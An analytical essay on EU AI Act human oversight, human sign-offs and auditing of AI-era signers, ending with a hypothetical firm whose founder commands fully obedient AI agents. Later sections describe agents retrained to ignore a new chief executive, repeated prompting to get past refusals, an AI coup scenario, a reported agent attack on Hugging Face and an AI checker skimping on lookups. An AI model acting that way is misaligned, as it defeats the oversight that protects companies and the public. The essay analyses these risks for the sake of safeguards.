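Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those companies use to screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan. For most of these systems, it requires oversight by a person but no signature. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in 2026, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system.

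These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026 only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

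*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for an effective overseer. She needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when she should, control over her own conduct (which fatigue can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 deals mainly with power and knowledge. It sets no maximum caseload, and it does not protect an overseer whose employer thinks she stops the system too often. Another article of the Act requires overseers to have the necessary authority, but this would help her only if somebody enforced it.

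Regulators will find enforcement difficult. Bauer (2026) notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that outsiders can see whether a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether she could detect a bad output. Bauer runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but his observation is sound. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that some organisations add a person only to satisfy a requirement, which gives an automated process a "veneer of human oversight". Gaube and colleagues consider the most serious failure to be an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means to do it.

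The Act comes closest to requiring a true sign-off for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule's explanatory recital, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. Police and border forces have some of the strongest reasons to use this technology, so the waiver could remove much of the protection.

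### AI that works for the signer

When AI replaces a signer's colleagues, she loses the people she used to ask about an odd figure. An AI assistant of her own could partly make up for this by tracing each number to its source, listing what changed since the last draft and helping her write down her reasons for refusing. In Aghion and Tirole's model, such a tool reduces the burden of studying a proposal. If it cut that burden to a fifth, the signer's optimal effort with a very reliable AI proposer would rise from about 0.07 to 0.35.

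The employer can supply an AI assistant that helps the signer catch errors. But if the assistant is meant to help the signer refuse, a licensing body or regulator should choose it, and the employer should have no access to its instructions or to the signer's questions. The employer would still have to open its files to the assistant, and could hide information by keeping it elsewhere.

The assistant also needs to differ from the system that drafted the document. Bauer models the chance that somebody can establish that an AI failed as *θ*₀(1 − *ξκ*), where *θ*₀ is the chance when the checker shares nothing with the drafting system, *ξ* is how heavily the two rely on the same model, and *κ* is the share of errors that AI systems have in common. Suppose the chance is 90% with an unrelated checker, and AI systems have half of all errors in common. If the checker and the drafting system use the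 same model, *ξ* is 1 and the chance falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.5), or 45%.

The problem is worse if the company is deliberately trying to mislead the signer. If it knows which model she uses, it can test hundreds of wordings of a misleading document on its own copy of the model and send her one that passes. This would be harder if she used a different model from the company's, or if her choice of model were kept secret.

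An AI checker can also neglect its work when it expects few errors, as a person can. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model reviewed drafts and could look up the figures behind them. When told that only 2% of drafts contained an error, the model looked up nothing in about three cases out of four. With one lookup it caught a third of the planted errors, and with nine it caught them all. Unlike a tired person, the model can be set to make all nine lookups every time.

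A good AI assistant may leave the signer worse at working without it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that decides how much practice its human checkers get. In their illustration, 99.3% of errors are detected with the best automated checker and 86.8% with the worst, so the organisation with the best checker stops giving its people routine practice. When that checker first fails, they detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for people who had worked with the worst one. A signer who had lost practice in this way would be much less able to challenge a disputed document if the employer cut off the assistant that day.

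Nuclear regulators guard against this kind of decline by requiring a minimum amount of practice. An American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and must pass an operating test every year. A signer could similarly be required to prepare a few documents a month without AI.

### Sixteen signers or two

Suppose an organisation produces 10,000 documents a month, about as many as Jeffrey Stephan may have signed in his busiest month. Reading each one for 15 minutes takes 2,500 hours a month, which requires about 16 full-time signers working 160 hours each. If each signer costs $150,000 a year, that adds $20 to every document. This is cheap for an affidavit that can lead to a family losing its home, but expensive for a small insurance claim.

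| What the signers do | Hours a month | Full-time signers | What happens to one dishonest document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 10,000 documents for 15 minutes each | 2,500 | 16 | Somebody reads it |
| Read a random 5% for 15 minutes each | 125 | 1 | There is a 5% chance that somebody reads it |
| Decide 40 exceptions and rule changes, at three hours each | 120 | 1 | Nobody reads it unless it needed an exception |

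Each document gets in front of a person only if signers read everything, but that arrangement creates 16 signers who can substitute for one another. If each would refuse an improper document with probability 0.9 and a manager can take it to all of them in turn, the document is stopped only if all 16 refuse, and the chance of that is about 19%. To keep the chance at 90%, the organisation would have to assign documents at random and forbid anyone to take a document to another signer after a refusal.

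Checking an AI system's work is also dull. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 82 exam answers that an AI system had graded and 20 minutes to check them, less than 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the system's weak points or making sure that borderline grades were fair.

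In some places there is already too much for people to read. Each week, Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' activity as potentially harmful, and people review about 50 of them, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. No law requires a signature on these records. If each took 15 minutes to read, reading them all would take 625 people working 40 hours a week.

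Most organisations would probably do best to combine the methods in the last two rows of the table. One signer approves or refuses changes that affect thousands of documents, such as a new threshold or a new list of records to search. Another reads a random sample of documents, which would reveal a common error and might expose a rule change that nobody had submitted for approval. Together they need 245 hours a month, about a tenth of the time it takes to read everything. The law would have to define which changes need a signature, because an organisation could otherwise call an important change routine. A single dishonest document would still usually get through, so this arrangement suits work where one bad document does limited harm, but not work such as approving bridges.

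### How an outsider could tell whether a sign-off is real

The easiest figure to collect is the time a signer spends on each decision. A very short time is strong evidence of rubber-stamping if the file takes an hour to read, but weaker evidence if better tools have made reading faster. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, a new digital system cut the average review of a Pap test from 138 seconds to 70, and the results agreed with the final diagnosis about as well as before. Long times prove little, because a signer can leave a file open without reading it. Total hours worked are harder to fake, so a regulator should divide them by the number of documents the signer signed.

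A refusal rate of zero may mean that the signer is too compliant, or that nobody brings her anything improper. If the organisation knows that regulators watch the rate, signers can raise it by sending documents back over trivial faults, and managers can lower it by withdrawing a document before a signer formally refuses it. The rate is more informative if documents are assigned at random, because each signer then gets a similar mix. If 15 signers each refuse about 2% of their documents and a sixteenth has refused none of 600, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

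Planted errors give a better measure of attention, and Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report the share their reviewers miss. But the errors must be hard enough to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test that began with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. AI models found them so easily that the results were useless, and making harder ones meant deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. A missing page may likewise test a signer better than a wrong number. An outside body should plant the errors, because the organisation could choose easy ones or warn its staff.

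A signer can also catch more planted errors by objecting to almost everything. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation that had stopped practising could raise its detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no gain in skill, by accepting false alarms on 20% of sound documents instead of 5%. Regulators therefore need to know both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Even a perfect score shows only that the signer notices errors, not that she would refuse to sign when refusing is risky, because she risks nothing by reporting an error that a regulator planted.

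To judge whether a signer can refuse without being punished, an outsider would have to find out what happened to people who did refuse. Suppose four signers refused something important and two left within a year. If one employee in ten normally leaves each year, the chance that at least two of the four would leave is about 5%, which is suspicious but not proof of retaliation. Organisations can also hide retaliation by waiting 13 months to dismiss the signer, or by keeping her on and giving her nothing important to sign. Allan McDonald was demoted at Thiokol after *Challenger* but kept a job there, so a count of dismissals would have missed his demotion. And if one early dismissal frightened everyone else into signing, later years would show no refusals and no retaliation, so the record has to go back far enough to include that dismissal.

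## Could signers restrain a leader whose AI workforce always obeys?

Even a signer with time, independent facts and a secure job can stop only the acts that need her signature. Larkfield, a hypothetical listed American company that makes medicines and laboratory robots, illustrates how much a determined leader could do without one. It once employed 9,000 people. AI agents now do nearly all of their work, and 60 people remain, about 20 of them signers. The founder is the chief executive and owns most of the voting shares, so he picks the directors. The AI agents carry out any order he gives.

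### A year at Larkfield

Suppose the founder wants ten improper things in one year.

| Month | What he wants | Who else must sign | His easiest way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Break into a reporter's email | Nobody | None needed |
| March | Overstate last year's profit | The finance chief, the auditor and most of the directors | Replace the finance chief (a change of auditor would be public) |
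| April | Build a warehouse with too little steel | An engineer, before the permit office will approve it | Find another engineer, who must take over the design |
| May | Sell a substandard batch of medicine in the EU | The Qualified Person | Replace her, and tell the regulator |
| July | Borrow $500 million on false figures | The finance chief, if the lender insists | Find a less careful lender |
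| August | Sue a newspaper over a true story, to run up its costs | A lawyer | Ask other lawyers |
| September | Stockpile flaws in software that banks and government agencies use | Nobody | None needed |
| October | Send voters a million messages against a bill, under invented names | Nobody | None needed |
| November | Retrain the agents to obey him even if the board dismisses him | Nobody | None needed |
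| December | Understate the company's tax | Nobody | He signs the return himself |

The even split is accidental, but the pattern holds beyond this example. Signature rules mostly protect outsiders, such as investors, patients, judges and the people who work in the company's buildings, who would otherwise have to take its word. Internal orders rarely need a signature, and most speech doesn't either. Signers are therefore well placed to stop fraud and dangerous products, but not spying, propaganda or a change that makes the founder harder to remove.

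The July loan is a borderline case. No general law requires a finance chief to certify a loan application, but lenders often require it by contract. Lying to a federally insured bank is a crime, so her signature works much like a legally required one.

Some of the unsigned acts cost money and so show up in the accounts, but the amounts may be tiny. Auditors often start by looking for errors larger than about 5% of pre-tax profit, although a smaller payment can matter if it is illegal. If Larkfield's pre-tax profit is $1 billion, that threshold is $50 million, while breaking into the reporter's email might cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

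The November order may be the most serious of the ten. It takes no money from anyone and may well be legal, but under it the agents would ignore any new chief executive the board later appointed.

### Why he would still need the signers

Larkfield's agents can draft a deed, a loan agreement or a lawsuit in seconds, but other people decide whether the founder gets the land, the money or the judge's order. As long as those people insist on a valid signature, he can't get these things through obedient agents alone.

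One refusal can also lead to others. If the auditor won't sign in March, Larkfield can't file a complete annual report. Loan agreements commonly treat missing audited accounts as a default, the stock exchange can start to delist the shares, and for at least a year the company loses its quickest way of selling new shares. If the founder's stake is worth $20 billion, a fall in the share price like Super Micro's after EY resigned would cost him nearly $7 billion on paper, which gives him a strong reason to correct the accounts.

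Outsiders learn more from a signer's refusal when few other people inside the organisation could alert them. At the old Larkfield, perhaps 200 people would have come across an attempt to break into a reporter's email. If each had a 2% chance of telling an outsider, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would tell is 98%. If only three people know, it is 6%. Replacing expensive staff is ordinary business, but it also removes their scrutiny, whether or not the founder planned that.

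He loses too, because some of those colleagues would have talked him out of bad ideas. The company also becomes easier to capture. A rival or government that wanted to control the old Larkfield had to win over thousands of people, but now it could bribe or threaten one man, or steal his password.

The same departures leave the signers worse informed, and Larkfield's finance chief may know only what the agents report.

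### How he could get away from them

The founder can often rearrange the business so that fewer people have to sign. If he buys out the other shareholders, most of the securities rules no longer apply, including the officers' certifications and the compulsory audit. He can buy a finished warehouse instead of building one, and borrow from a private fund that asks fewer questions than a bank. Some of these moves also need signatures, but only once.

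He can also afford to be selective. If the 8,940 people he replaced cost $150,000 each, he saves about $1.3 billion a year, before the cost of the AI. With 3% of that he could pay each of his 20 signers $2 million, and the payments could pass as ordinary salaries. He would hire people he found easy to work with and promote the agreeable ones, and after a few years those more willing to refuse him would have left. The outside auditor, engineers and lawyers are harder to influence this way because they have other clients, though a client as large as Larkfield could still matter a great deal to them.

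Signers are also slow. Larkfield reports its accounts every quarter, so the effects of an order given on 1 April would first appear in a report due around 9 August, about 130 days later. Forethought expects that advanced AI could do at least a month's worth of human thinking in a day. At that rate, each of the founder's agents would have done more than ten years' thinking before the finance chief was asked to sign accounts that showed the order's effects. Even if the agents were much slower than that, the founder could often finish carrying out his plan before she saw those accounts.

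A leader with enough power may stop caring whether his documents are valid. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces all its employees, takes in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment, and builds factories and general-purpose robots on a huge scale. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones and declares himself acting head of state.

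Signers would have had chances to stop the leader early on. An engineer could have refused to seal the drawings for the factories, and an auditor could have held up the accounts that investors relied on. But they would have had to object to what looked like a lawful robotics business, before anyone knew its purpose. Once he had the drones, withholding a signature would not have stopped him.

A head of government can also choose more willing signers, as the Justice Department tried to do in the Adams and Comey cases, or persuade the legislature to abolish the requirement. Signers have the most influence over any leader while he still depends on banks, courts and customers who might turn him away.

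### How likely is a company like Larkfield?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would probably consider Larkfield unrealistic for decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they predict that people and organisations will stay in control of AI even when it is much more advanced than today's, and that controlling it will make up a growing share of people's jobs. If they are right, Larkfield would still employ many people to supervise its agents, and the finance chief would have colleagues to ask.

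Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow because organisations adapt slowly. Electric power did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes could cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old.

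They also expect regulators to respond to new dangers. Automated trading is thought to have contributed to the 2010 "flash crash" in American share prices, and regulators then introduced new limits such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. A circuit breaker acts faster than any signer could, but it responds only to things that a regulator has thought to measure.

Events since then have supported only part of their forecast. They judged that AI's effect on real-world software engineering appeared modest, but by September 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. Lawyers were filing AI-drafted briefs before most courts had rules on them. Utah's prescription pilot, however, still had a physician approving every renewal after seven months. Rules seem to slow the step that a person must sign much more than the work that leads up to it, and they hardly slow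 work that nobody signs. If so, companies will automate fastest where no signer reviews the work.

Forethought is more worried, partly because it considers far more capable AI, but its safeguards also rely on institutions. Several of them would in effect create new sign-offs where Larkfield has none:

- More than one person would have to approve access to an AI model that lacks safety restrictions.
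- Separate human teams would control different stages of AI development, even after AI could do all of the work.
- Large groups of autonomous weapons would need orders from several senior officials, and a court might be able to veto them.

A similar rule at Larkfield could require approval from two people the founder did not appoint for any change in whom the agents obey. That would cover the November order. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It argues this is harder when other powerful people benefit from the safeguards, or when they are part of a contract with another organisation. It also thinks many leaders would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even a removable safeguard might prevent some attempts.

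### What if the agents refuse?

Larkfield's agents obey every order because the example assumes it. Developers say they want their models to behave differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guide to how its models should act, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, followed by those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. The root rules are mostly prohibitions, including on violating laws. The instructions of a founder who rents the model rank below these rules, so the model should refuse his order to break into the reporter's email.

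A rule against agents breaking the law has the great advantage of applying to all of the founder's orders, including those that never reach a signer, because agents carry them all out. But it won't stop orders that are harmful but legal, and retraining the agents may be one of these. The law can also be unclear, particularly if two officials each claim the authority to give an order. Forethought warns that leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade other AI systems to comply.

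OpenAI's rules forbid its models to act as enforcers of the law or morality, for example by whistleblowing, so an agent that refuses an order should not then report it on its own initiative. OpenAI itself monitors how people use its models and, after human review, may alert the authorities to an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety, which would presumably not include false accounts. Forethought wants AI systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. OpenAI's caution is reasonable for everyday work, because a model that sees one email out of context could easily accuse an innocent person. It makes less sense for an attempted coup, where a refusal that nobody hears about gives the leader time to try something else.

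Models may also fail to follow the rules. OpenAI said its models did not yet fully follow the 2025 version. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside evaluator's report on how about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face that July. It describes one agent that declined to take part and between three and six that considered alerting humans but did not. Nobody had ordered the attack, so this is only indirect evidence of how agents would respond to an unlawful order, but it still suggests they may not warn people outside the organisation.

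The founder can also get round an agent's refusal more easily than a person's. He can download a different model and retrain it to comply, or he can ask the same one again. If a model wrongly complies once in 100 attempts, and each attempt is independent, 300 attempts give him a 95% chance of success. A lawyer who was repeatedly asked to file the same baseless lawsuit would remember the earlier requests. The model's provider could detect the repetition if it kept records and somebody looked at them.

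The head of an AI developer would have an even easier time. OpenAI states in its rules that models without the usual restrictions can be very useful for safety testing, although the models it releases to the public should follow the rules. Forethought fears that a chief executive could demand such a model for unmonitored personal use, arguing that it would make him more productive.

An AI agent's refusal also has no legal effect. A court won't reject a complaint because an AI system declined to draft it. If AI refusal replaced human signers, the founder could have another model draft the document, and the filing would still be valid. OpenAI's principles for national security work rule out mass domestic surveillance but also call for "appropriate human judgment and accountability" in high-consequence settings.

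The two would do more together. Suppose the law required Larkfield's AI provider to send the auditor a record of every order that the agents had refused as unlawful. The January order would then reach someone who is licensed, does not work for Larkfield and has a legal duty to follow up signs of an illegal act. The agent would not have to decide by itself whom to tell. The record would have to be short and confidential, because honest customers would worry about their secrets and hundreds of harmless misunderstandings could hide the one serious case. The founder could escape the requirement by running his own model, unless the law also covered companies that do so.

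A human signer could protect the agents' rules in return. If changing what the agents refuse to do required the signature of someone the founder can't dismiss, he would need that person's signature before he could make the agents obey him.
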